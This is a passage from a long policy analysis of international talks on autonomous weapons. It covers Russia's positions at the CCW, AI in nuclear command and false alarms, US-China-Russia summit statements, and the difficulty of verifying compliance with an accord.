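Russia considers the CCW the only suitable forum for discussing autonomous weapons. It explained its vote against the 2024 resolution in the Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). Russia argued that the CCW's expert group includes all the key states working on the technology and balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence. It accused the resolution's sponsors of trying to start a parallel process in New York, opposed "artificial deadlines" and voted against ten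 individual paragraphs.

The point about membership has some force, since rules that the main producers reject would not restrain their weapons, but it does not explain why the parties must decide unanimously. At a CCW meeting in November, a clear majority of the parties backed a protocol, and they could have begun negotiating one if the forum decided by vote. The consensus rule lets Russia block a text that most parties want.

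In June, Russia said that talks on military AI should build only on documents that all states support. It cited the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons as examples that do not qualify, because some countries had voted against them. Under this rule, a government could keep a resolution out of later talks by opposing it.

Russia is willing to discuss military AI in general outside the CCW. It proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to every UN member but can only make recommendations. It rejected a new working group, citing the UN's shortage of money. It called the REAIM summits "destructive", arguing that a narrow circle of states would write standards there and later impose them on everyone else. Like China, it objects to the term "responsible" use, and it asked who would decide whether a state's use was responsible, and by what criteria. According to Hiebert,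 Russia was among the states that refused the A Coruña declaration.

### Why Russia contests the role of observers

The dispute that blocked the November agenda had been building for several years. It concerns chapter 10 of the CCW's rules of procedure, which covers campaign groups and regional bodies such as the European Union. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia said the chapter gives these organisations no automatic right to speak in plenary sessions, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia complained that observers had made "accusatory, politicized statements" against parties in 2022 and 2023.

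Russia let observers take part in the September meeting because the agenda was technical, but only if they kept to their own fields and accused nobody. It said its consent would set no precedent for November and would be void if observers ignored these conditions. It also complained that EU countries had resisted an earlier compromise.

Reaching Critical Will reports in *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* that Russia had already raised the objection in 2023, leading the parties to hold their whole annual meeting informally and negotiate the outcome in private.

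Much of the criticism of Russia in the CCW concerns Ukraine. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that in 2024, 46 states expressed deep concern about reports that Russia was breaking its obligations under the convention there. Campaigners quoted by The Straits Times suggested that Russia blocked the November agenda to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in the war. Excluding observers would only partly prevent such criticism, because the governments that criticise Russia are parties to the convention and can still speak. But it would silence groups that investigate attacks, and it moved most of the week's talks behind closed doors.

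Governments can reasonably ask observers to speak about subjects they know. A ban on accusing a party is harder to defend, because governments cannot properly review a convention if outside experts may not name a state that breaks it. Russia has also not explained who would decide which statements are politicised, although it objects to the term "responsible" use for the same reason.

### How autonomous are Russia's drones in Ukraine?

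Automatic target recognition software compares images from a drone's camera with types of object it has been trained to recognize, such as tanks or trucks. It does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon, because the pilot may still choose the target. The same equipment might let a drone choose a target after losing contact with its pilot, so investigators who recover a wreck may be unable to tell whether the pilot or the drone chose the target in a particular attack.

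In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako describes the Russian systems as semi-autonomous, with machine vision helping them navigate and recognise targets while human commanders still make the final decision to attack. This general description may not hold for every model. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. If so, Russia has a weapon that fits the Geneva characterisation. But the claim comes from Russia's enemy in the war, and the drone's ability to choose a target does not prove that it has attacked anyone without a person's decision.

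Other Russian drones leave the pilot in full control. Some trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands despite radio jamming. The pilot can call off the attack until the last moment. Mako writes that Russian forces have nevertheless used such drones to hunt civilians. In 2025, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288, 120% more casualties than the year before. That year Russia told the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe that accusations of "irresponsible" use of advanced weapons were unfounded or relied on fabricated evidence.

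Mako concludes that Russia's AI-enhanced drones are more likely to weaken compliance with the law than to strengthen it. The casualty figures cannot establish this, because they do not separate drones with AI from drones without it, and the cable-guided drones were under direct human control. The figures are better evidence against Russia's claim that states can resolve every concern by applying existing law in good faith, since more accurate weapons protect civilians only if the people who launch them want to avoid hitting civilians.

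### If existing law is enough, why not restate it?

If existing law already contains every rule that autonomous weapons need, Russia should have no reason to oppose a text that only restates it. Russia accepted a largely non-specific text of this kind in September 2026. The day before the text was adopted, Russia called the draft "another step in the right direction", according to a United Nations transcript. But it kept resisting negotiations in November, when one draft proposed a protocol that, according to an AFP report carried by HeadTopics, would essentially codify humanitarian law.

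Russia does not appear to have publicly explained why it opposes new rules, and its June paper contains an argument for restating existing law. In that paper, Russia wrote that a unified, clear understanding of how existing law works in practice for military AI is "a necessary precondition" for states to meet their obligations. If so, the law is not quite sufficient as it stands.

Russia's papers suggest two reasons why it might still object. Humanitarian law does not specify how large an area a munition may search. If negotiators spelled out the law in detail, they might set a limit, which would reduce the freedom Russia claims to choose its own form of control. Russia may also fear that a separate protocol would stigmatise the weapons. In 2024 it opposed sorting weapons into "good" and "bad", and treating highly automated systems as a special category.

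Even restating existing law faithfully can be difficult. In den Bosch deleted a paragraph in September because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have made existing duties look optional. Russia could therefore reasonably worry that negotiators would change the law while trying to restate it.

These reasons are coherent, but they concern who interprets the law rather than whether the law is sufficient. If Russia feared only new duties, it could ask for a clause stating that the protocol creates none. Its reported refusal to negotiate at all suggests that it mainly wants to keep deciding for itself how the law applies to its own weapons. The claim that existing law is sufficient supports opposing new prohibitions, but it is a poor reason to refuse talks on explaining that law.

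### Principle, war or bargaining?

Russia's consistency supports the view that it objects on principle. Its 2017 paper came more than four years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its later refusal to negotiate was in line with its 2024 paper for the CCW parties, which offered further talks under a "discussion mandate" (Russian Federation, 2024). But a government can also hold a consistent legal position because the position suits its armed forces, so consistency doesn't establish Russia's motive.

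The Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times that Russia, like the United States and other leading developers, wants more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in May 2023 that many delegations prioritized human control, but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Radio jamming in Ukraine gives Russia an obvious reason to want its weapons to be more autonomous.

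However, a protocol would hardly have affected the current fighting. The plan that most parties backed would have produced a draft in 2028, and Russia could have declined to ratify it. The September elements would also exclude most drones if a pilot chooses the target. If Russia wants freedom from restrictions, it more likely wants it for weapons it expects to field later.

Some evidence suggests that Russia was also pursuing other disputes. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that on the Thursday of the conference, Russia demanded changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. Its dispute with the EU over observers also predates the November mandate. But press accounts do not describe Russia offering to accept negotiations in return for a concession on either subject, so they are stronger evidence of obstruction than of bargaining.

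Russia may instead have been bargaining over the mandate. Løvold writes that delegates suspected a "two-level game", in which a negotiator cites instructions from home to win concessions. The other governments did weaken the text several times that night, but they would have faced the same choice if the Russian delegate really had no authority to agree. The legal objection seems to best explain Russia's long opposition to a protocol, while the war better explains why it fought so hard over observers.

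### Where Russia and the United States part

Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is sufficient, and both prefer voluntary guidelines to a protocol. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours proposing changes to the September text and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. Neither government wants a common minimum for human control. The United States relies on the word "appropriate" to avoid one, while Russia argues that each state has the right to choose its own controls.

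The United States and Russia differ more over prohibitions. In its 2023 draft articles, the United States was willing to list autonomous weapons that existing law forbids. On 3 September 2026, it told the expert group that the draft dealt well with the need to identify prohibitions and regulate other weapons. Russia reportedly rejected the words "prohibitions and restrictions" in November, even in a mandate that did not guarantee a binding result.

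Russia and the United States also have different treaty obligations. Russia is a party to Additional Protocol I and can cite Article 36 as a duty it already has. The United States never ratified the protocol, so it examines more closely any text that presents the protocol's rules as binding on everyone. In September it told the group that its main remaining concern was to state the law accurately, and noted that delegations were parties to different treaties.

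The United States has also done more to explain its policy, publishing Directive 3000.09 and sponsoring the 2023 Political Declaration. Russia rejects the idea of international standards for "responsible" use. American officials asked for five years of work towards guidelines, while Russia wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion.

These differences would matter most if the United States offered its draft articles as a protocol. Russia could no longer argue that the text came from states that do not build the weapons. It would have to either accept negotiations or openly oppose prohibitions that the United States already regards as law.

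## Does concern for nuclear stability help or hinder an accord?

The United States and China have publicly agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia and India have not made that commitment, although both say their political leaders decide on nuclear use. Fear of accidental nuclear war has therefore brought some governments closer together. But AI makes governments fear that an enemy could find and destroy their nuclear forces in a first strike, which gives Russia, China and India reasons to want more military AI.

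### How AI could upset strategic stability

Strategic stability depends on each nuclear-armed state believing that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. A rival that expects retaliation has little reason to strike first, and a state that trusts its weapons to survive can take time to check whether a warning of attack is real.

AI could make warnings of a nuclear attack more or less reliable. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and radar tracks the missiles. Software could compare data from many sensors and dismiss harmless events. But nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train the software on missile tests and simulations. It might mistake an unfamiliar event for an attack, and an enemy could try to feed it misleading data.

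AI's effect on decision time is also uncertain. A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, while one from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Faster analysis could leave leaders more of that time to think. But AI could also leave them less if commanders came to expect a decision as soon as the software had an answer, or if an enemy's AI-assisted attacks moved so fast that leaders feared losing their command posts before they could respond.

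Better tracking threatens the weapons themselves. Russia, China and India put some of their nuclear missiles on vehicles and some on submarines because moving weapons are hard to target. An hour after a satellite photographs a launcher that can drive at 50 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area is only about 220 square kilometres. More satellites shorten the gap between images, and AI can search far more images than human analysts could in the time available.

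Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks light and radar. AI could help pick a faint engine noise out of recordings from many underwater sensors, but only if the sound reached at least one of them.

Even with excellent tracking, a first strike would be very risky. If a country had 100 mobile missiles and the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each one, five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be below 1%. With a 99% chance for each missile, that would rise to about 37%. These figures hold only if each attack succeeds or fails independently, but one breakthrough in tracking could expose many missiles at once, and the defender might not know that its enemy had made it. A government could therefore start to doubt that its forces would survive well before a disarming strike became possible.

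### A false alarm, minute by minute

A hypothetical country's satellite registers sunlight reflected from high clouds as five missile launches. The country could have officers check the warning, or it could let software order retaliation once the software's confidence passes a set level.

| Minute | Officers check the warning | Software can order retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A satellite registers five flashes over an enemy missile field | The satellite registers the same flashes |
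| 1 | Software reports five launches with 95% confidence | The software's confidence passes the set level |
| 3 | An officer doubts that an enemy would start a nuclear war with five missiles and asks for more data | The software orders retaliation |
| 6 | A second satellite, viewing from another angle, shows no heat from rocket engines | The first missiles leave their silos, and nobody can recall them |
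| 12 | Radar shows nothing where missiles should be rising over the horizon | The enemy's leaders have confirmed a real attack and are discussing their response |
| 15 | The officers report a false alarm | The enemy launches its own missiles before it can lose them |
| 36 | Nothing happens | The first warheads land |

The officer also has an idea of what a real attack would look like, which is not in the sensor data. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, faced almost this situation in September 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm before radar could show whether he was right, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger.

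The software's stated confidence is a poor guide because nuclear attacks are so rare that a system that is almost never wrong on an ordinary day could still be wrong nearly every time it reports an attack. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and the software never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. The chance that an alarm is real is then 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001), or about 1%. These numbers are invented, and an alarm during a crisis would deserve more weight.

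Engineers could also guard against false alarms by programming the software to wait for radar. But they cannot foresee every kind of false alarm, which is the argument for keeping a person involved. That person needs independent evidence. An officer who sees only "five missiles, 95%" may trust it, as people often did in the experiments on automation bias. If the missiles seemed to come from a nearby submarine, the officers would have only a few minutes for all their checks.

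### What each power has promised

In a joint 2022 paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning stage. This suggests that a person must help to produce the assessment that reaches the president, but it does not ban AI from early warning.

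The United States put the same commitment in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, but left it out of the version it opened to other states that November. Congress's defence law for 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

In May 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to match the three countries' commitment. China partly did so that November, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments' accounts of the meeting include this statement, so there is little doubt that they agreed to it.

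The 2024 statement is narrower than the 2022 commitment because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind that decision. If software wrongly reported five incoming missiles and a president approved retaliation because of the report, the president would still have complied with the 2024 statement. Under the 2022 wording, other governments could also ask who had checked the report.

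Russia does not appear to have made a comparable promise about AI. Its nuclear doctrine of November 2024 gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not limit the software that may advise him. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership. People who worked on Soviet nuclear forces have said that a small crew in a bunker would make the final decision. Russia publishes little about how the system works now, so other states cannot tell how much of it is automatic.

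India's doctrine, published in January 2003, allows only the civilian political leadership to authorise nuclear retaliation, through the Nuclear Command Authority. India has also said it will not use nuclear weapons first. It does not seem to have made a separate public promise on AI, and its doctrine does not address how software might shape the warning leaders receive. India could probably endorse the 2024 wording without changing its doctrine.

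### The General Assembly vote on nuclear command

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Nearly 120 states voted for it, fewer than ten voted against and more than 40 abstained. A resolution on autonomous weapons received 164 votes the same day, which means that many governments supported that resolution but not the nuclear one.

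The United States and Russia were among the opponents. The United States was probably not rejecting human control, which it had already promised in 2022. It also voted that day against the resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI in general, which suggests that it objected to the Assembly making any rules on the subject.

Russia usually demands agreed terms before any prohibitions and texts that every state supports, and both demands would also apply to nuclear command. Nuclear-armed states might also object because most Assembly members have no nuclear weapons and command systems are among the most secret a government has. These explanations are inferences from the governments' wider positions, not reasons they gave for this vote.

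### What the official dialogue has produced

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. A new dialogue followed Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' official texts, which match closely. Under both, the two governments would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese text uses "AI".

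China's foreign ministry also said the two countries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A military line could be more useful in a false alarm than the AI channel because officers could ask their counterparts directly about a suspected launch, though they would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

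The published descriptions do not specify which incidents the AI channel covers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He said that before the channel could work, both governments would have to make AI companies report serious incidents at home and then agree on which ones to pass on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Her proposal is not a known part of the agreement.

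The dialogue's next round was due in November. In a speech that month, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place or what it produced.

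At a panel covered by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Trump told reporters after the September summit that the United States would not slow its work on AI and that he did not want to share its lead.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November, the fourth day of the Review Conference in Geneva. American delegates at the conference said the two leaders had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, but the Chinese record of the meeting is much more general.

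Xi called for closer communication on the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account does not mention autonomous weapons or military decisions. Xi's statements were not a new concession, since he had used nearly the same words at the White House two months earlier (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

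Bessent gave the more specific American account to the television channel CNBC the day after the meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a person being involved.

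The first rule could cover the choice of every target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. A president who ordered an invasion would then satisfy the second rule even if thousands of drones went on to choose their own targets. That rule would add almost nothing to current practice and would fall well short of the control and judgment that the September elements require for autonomous weapons.

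TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or timing. The two leaders probably agreed in general terms that people should stay in charge of military AI, but the evidence does not show that China accepted a rule on autonomous weapons.

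The agreement also did not ease the dispute over access to technology. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened controls on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said the understanding on human involvement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries.

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi later that day for the three leaders' first meeting together. Their statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points and does not mention AI. In the last point, the leaders repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The United States and the Soviet Union used that sentence in 1985, and the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty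 repeated it in January 2022.

The dialogue could in time take up AI in nuclear command, since a false warning is a nuclear risk. But the declaration sets no date for the dialogue, and Putin acknowledged that the text had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). India took no part. The following night in Geneva, Russia rejected the word "negotiate", so the summit evidently did not soften its position on autonomous weapons.

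### Why fear of a disarming strike works against an accord

Each lost launcher matters more to a country with a smaller arsenal. The United States and Russia each have several thousand warheads, while India has fewer than 200. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, cites a Pentagon projection that China will have 1,000 by the end of the decade. China and India therefore have more reason than the United States and Russia to worry about better tracking of their launchers.

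Missile defence makes the worry worse. In the earlier calculation, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each missile left five of 100 intact. No existing defence could reliably stop hundreds of missiles, but one that could stop five might make the attack look feasible. In January 2025 Trump ordered work on a defence of the whole United States, later named Golden Dome. That May, China and Russia jointly condemned the project as destabilising. American officials present it as protection against attack, but a rival has to consider how well it could stop the missiles that survived an American first strike.

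A state that fears such a strike can build more warheads, hide its launchers better, detect an attack sooner or find a way around the defence. AI could help with most of these, for example by controlling decoys or warning a launcher's crew when a satellite is about to pass overhead.

Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, uncrewed torpedo, is an extreme example. Putin announced it in 2018 as one of several answers to American missile defences. It would have to steer itself across an ocean to its target. A person would order the launch, which would satisfy a promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that person might be unable to stop the torpedo afterwards.

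Some of these remedies also make an accidental war more likely. The Pentagon believes China is developing the ability to launch its missiles on warning, before an enemy's warheads arrive. That would protect missiles in fixed silos, but it would give China's leaders only minutes to recognise a false alarm. The more a government fears losing its weapons on the ground, the harder it is to wait for a second satellite or radar to confirm an attack.

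India may worry about China tracking its launchers while wanting to track Pakistan's. Missile flight times between India and Pakistan are also short. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed missile that landed in Pakistan within minutes. Nobody died, and Pakistan did not retaliate, but its officers had far less time to judge the missile's purpose than in the illustration above.

Nuclear fears also affect the talks on conventional weapons. A munition that spends hours searching for a type of vehicle could hunt missile launchers as well as tanks. Limits on search area and duration, like those governments have discussed in Geneva, would make that harder. Russia and China rely on mobile launchers and could benefit, but neither seems to have made this argument for a protocol. They may care more about keeping similar weapons for themselves, or doubt that the United States would obey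 the limits in a nuclear war.

A rule against using AI to track nuclear missiles would address their fear more directly, but it would also raise old disputes in arms control. China could ask why it should give up a means of tracking American forces while the United States keeps a larger arsenal and builds missile defences. The United States could ask China to limit its growing arsenal in return.

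The two governments are far from settling those questions. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and Ozimek reports that American officials want China in any replacement. China refuses three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is smaller. After the Shenzhen summit, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), published by the Communist Party-linked newspaper Global Times, called three-way talks "neither fair nor realistic" at this stage. Bessent spoke of a "very robust discussion" on containing the growth of nuclear weapons, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), but The Korea Times found no announcement of arms control talks.

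### Can the narrow promise stand on its own?

Events in 2024 suggest that governments can separate human control of nuclear use from the rest of arms control. In July, China suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Four months later, it still joined the Lima statement on human control of nuclear use. The statement required no count of warheads and no limit on missile defence, and few leaders would want to give a machine their authority over nuclear weapons anyway.

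The promise was possible because it required little, which also limits its value. It rules out a fully automatic launch, which none of the four powers says it wants. It does less to stop a president from acting on a false report, which is the more likely danger. Extending the 2024 statement to cover the warning stage, as the 2022 commitment does, would address that danger. It would also require more of China and Russia, because a state that fears a disarming strike may think fast, automated warning helps keep its weapons safe.

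There is little sign that the nuclear promise has helped the talks on autonomous weapons. In the year after Lima, the United States moved from supporting the General Assembly's resolution to opposing it, and China abstained. Even if no protocol follows, the promise is still worth keeping because it lowers the risk of accidental nuclear war.

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is the best evidence that the promise could be broadened, because it describes human involvement in military decisions in general. A written version would have to specify whether a person approves each attack or only the start of an operation, and much the same question has divided governments in Geneva. China has not publicly confirmed even the looser version that Bessent described.

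## Would an accord work if compliance is hard to check or a great power stays out?

The United States, China, India and Russia each have a rival that might sign an accord and then break it. A government that gives up a useful weapon while its rival secretly keeps one can end up worse off than if neither had promised anything. This objection would remain even if negotiators resolved all the others. It is partly an inference from the rivalries, because the four governments' published papers on autonomous weapons focus more on law, definitions and forums than on cheating.

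### Why inspectors could miss an autonomous weapon

An inspector can count and measure missiles, but usually cannot tell from the outside whether a person or a program chooses the target. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security, notes that a "smart" missile may look the same as a "dumb" one because the difference lies in the software.

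A drone's software might mark every vehicle its camera sees and wait for the pilot to choose one. A programmer could change the software to attack the vehicle with the highest score without waiting. The drone would then select its own target using the same camera, processor and warhead. An army could send this change to thousands of drones overnight and reverse it before the next inspection.

Some violations are visible in a weapon's hardware. A munition with no radio receiver cannot be recalled, so its design alone would break a rule that people must be able to stop a weapon after launch. Having a receiver is only weak evidence of compliance, since the crew may never use it.

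Inspectors could examine the software itself, but this would expose military secrets. An enemy that learned which shapes a targeting program fails to recognise could disguise its tanks accordingly. CNAS suggests that future techniques might let inspectors verify how software behaves without seeing its contents, and points out that governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. But a state could update the software after the inspectors left, far more quickly than it could build missiles or a uranium enrichment plant.

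Devices that monitor the software continuously or code built permanently into a chip might solve this. But a monitor might raise an alarm over a routine update on the eve of a war, and other governments could mistake the update for a breach. With permanent code, an army would have to replace the chip to fix a fault or adapt to a new kind of jamming.

### When does cheating pay?

A government tempted to cheat can compare what it would gain with what it would risk. Let G be the military gain, L the loss if other states catch it, and p the chance that they do. Cheating pays when:

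G > p × L

Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating and loses 40 if caught. All the numbers in this calculation are invented. At a 25% chance of detection, the expected loss is 0.25 × 40 = 10, which equals the gain, so the chance must exceed 25% to deter cheating. This assumes the state keeps its gain even when caught. If it also has to give up the weapon, it gains from cheating only when (1 − p) × 10 > p × 40, where p is the chance of detection, and the threshold falls to 20%.

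| Situation | Gain | Loss if caught | Chance of detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| A war makes the weapon more useful | 30 | 40 | 75% |
| Rivals impose only light penalties | 10 | 12 | 83% |
| The penalties cost less than the weapon is worth | 10 | 8 | No chance is high enough |

The last two cases matter most for great powers. The United States, China and Russia can each veto Security Council sanctions against themselves, so if one of them cheated, its losses would come mainly from what rivals did on their own, such as fielding the same weapon. If the rivals were about to field it anyway, the cheater would lose little.

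A government that detects cheating also has to convince other governments. If its intelligence agency had a 60% chance of spotting a forbidden software mode, but could prove it to others in only a third of those cases, the effective chance of detection would be 20%, which is too low to deter cheating in the starting case.

Inspectors have more chances to detect a weapon that takes years to build. If each year's chance of detection is 10% and independent of the others, the chance over three years is about 27%, which would be just enough to deter a violation. But a state could change its software the night before an attack, leaving inspectors no time to detect it. Inspections are therefore better at deterring a slow build-up of banned hardware than a sudden change in how an army uses permitted drones.

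### Records, tests and warnings

One remedy is to require armed forces to record each attack. The record could include the sensor images, the software version, the time and the name of whoever approved the target. The Senate committee's defence bill would require American weapons to keep some of this information, and Sun Chenghao has proposed keeping detailed logs of failures.

An army could keep its records private and deposit a digital fingerprint of each one with a neutral body soon after the attack. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and any later change to the file would produce a different code. If another state disputed the attack, the army could give the record to investigators, who would recalculate the code and compare it with the deposited one.

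The match would prove that nobody had altered the record since the deposit, but not that the record was true. An officer could enter a false approval before the army calculated the code. Many drones also destroy themselves on impact, and a jammed drone cannot send back its last images. The record would then lack the part of the flight when the drone was most likely to be acting alone. Records would be much more useful for helping a government investigate its own forces than for exposing a government that had decided to lie.

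Shared test standards have a similar weakness, because a state could test one version of the software and field another. But it would often have little reason to, because an army that skips realistic tests risks hitting its own soldiers. It therefore gains less by cheating on a testing rule than by secretly keeping a banned weapon, and when that gain (G in the formula) is small, even a low chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Governments could agree on test conditions, such as dust, decoys and lost radio contact, and exchange summaries of the results without sharing the software.

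Incident notification would require a state to warn others quickly when an autonomous system malfunctioned near their forces. The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement in 1972, which set rules and signals to prevent clashes between their ships and aircraft at sea, and they met every year to discuss incidents. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, so each had a reason to comply even if it distrusted the other. CNAS suggests similar rules for uncrewed naval vessels operating near other ships, since the crews of those ships could see how the vessels behave without knowing anything about their software.

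A government could still call a deliberate attack a malfunction. The United States and China might use their planned AI incident channel to warn each other of malfunctions, though its scope is still unclear.

### Limits that other states can see

A stricter approach is to limit things that satellites and soldiers can observe, such as the size, range, number or location of weapons. CNAS argues that governments that feared swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, regardless of their autonomy. Inspectors would then not need to examine the software.

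The United States and the Soviet Union used this method in 1987, when they banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They were mainly worried about nuclear missiles, but a missile's range was much easier to check than its warhead, so the ban covered conventional missiles too.

Such a rule also takes away weapons that nobody objects to. Small drones account for a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, and armies are unlikely to give up remotely piloted ones just to make autonomous ones easier to find. Soldiers can also turn a civilian drone into a weapon by attaching a grenade. Limits on numbers make more sense for uncrewed warships and large combat aircraft, which are expensive, take months to build and are hard to hide.

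Governments could also restrict where forces use autonomous weapons. The *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024), by the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for limits on AI, says a treaty would probably ban some weapons and limit when and where the rest could be used. Other states could see that a munition had struck a town, but they might not be able to tell whether it had chosen the target itself. So a rule that anyone could check would have to keep all munitions of that type out of towns, including those controlled by a person.

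Rules on use also have a poor record in wartime. In the 1930s the major naval powers agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first bringing the crews to safety. A submarine had to surface to do this, which exposed it to attack, and both sides abandoned the rule in the Second World War. CNAS concludes from cases like this that complete bans on a weapon tend to last longer than rules that permit it only in some circumstances.

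That lesson is a problem for the two-tier approach, under which most autonomous weapons would stay legal with restrictions. A duty to keep a drone in contact with its operator could fail for the same reason as the submarine rule, because jamming would put a military that obeyed at a disadvantage just when the fighting was hardest. A limit built into the weapon, such as automatic deactivation after an hour, relies less on a commander's restraint under pressure, although programmers could remove it.

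### What carries over from research on data centres

Researchers have studied verification in more detail for another problem, checking how countries develop the most powerful AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two attach outside devices to the chips, one to read the data passing between them and the other to measure things like their power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

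All six are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Such projects need large data centres, and only a few companies can make the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking the chips from the factory onwards. Inspectors could begin at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed.

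Hardly any of this counting would work for weapons. A drone can recognise a truck with one small processor of a kind also used in cameras and cars. An army can train the recognition software on far fewer chips than a leading language model needs, then copy it onto any number of drones. Even a perfect list of the world's advanced chips would not show which drones attack only with a pilot's approval.

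The methods that rely on people carry over better. Someone has to write the software that removes the pilot's approval, others have to test it and train crews to use it, and any of them might talk. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and the treaty provided for no routine inspections. Western governments learned much of the programme's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, when the programme had been running for well over a decade.

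Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. Thousands of people worked on Soviet biological weapons, but a software change could involve a few dozen engineers. The engineers making the change would be bound by military secrecy and could face prison or worse for reporting it to a foreign inspector.

Some technical methods might also help. Certain chips can run a program in a sealed area, so two governments could test a model together without either seeing the other's data. In principle, a targeting program could be tested the same way without revealing its weaknesses. It is harder to prove that the tested program is also the one on every drone. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that start only with approved software, but rivals would have to trust the chip's maker, and armies would have to fit such chips to huge numbers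 of cheap weapons.

The overlap is greatest for decision-support systems that run on large models in a data centre. If a government ever let inspectors in, they might confirm which model a headquarters was using, but they could not learn from the chips how carefully an officer had considered the model's proposals.

Scher and Thiergart write that, even for data centres, the vast majority of these tools need years of research before they are ready, though physical access can often replace the missing technology. Such access is hardest to get for weapons, because a state would have to open its military bases and arms factories to a rival.

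### Can an accord hold without inspectors?

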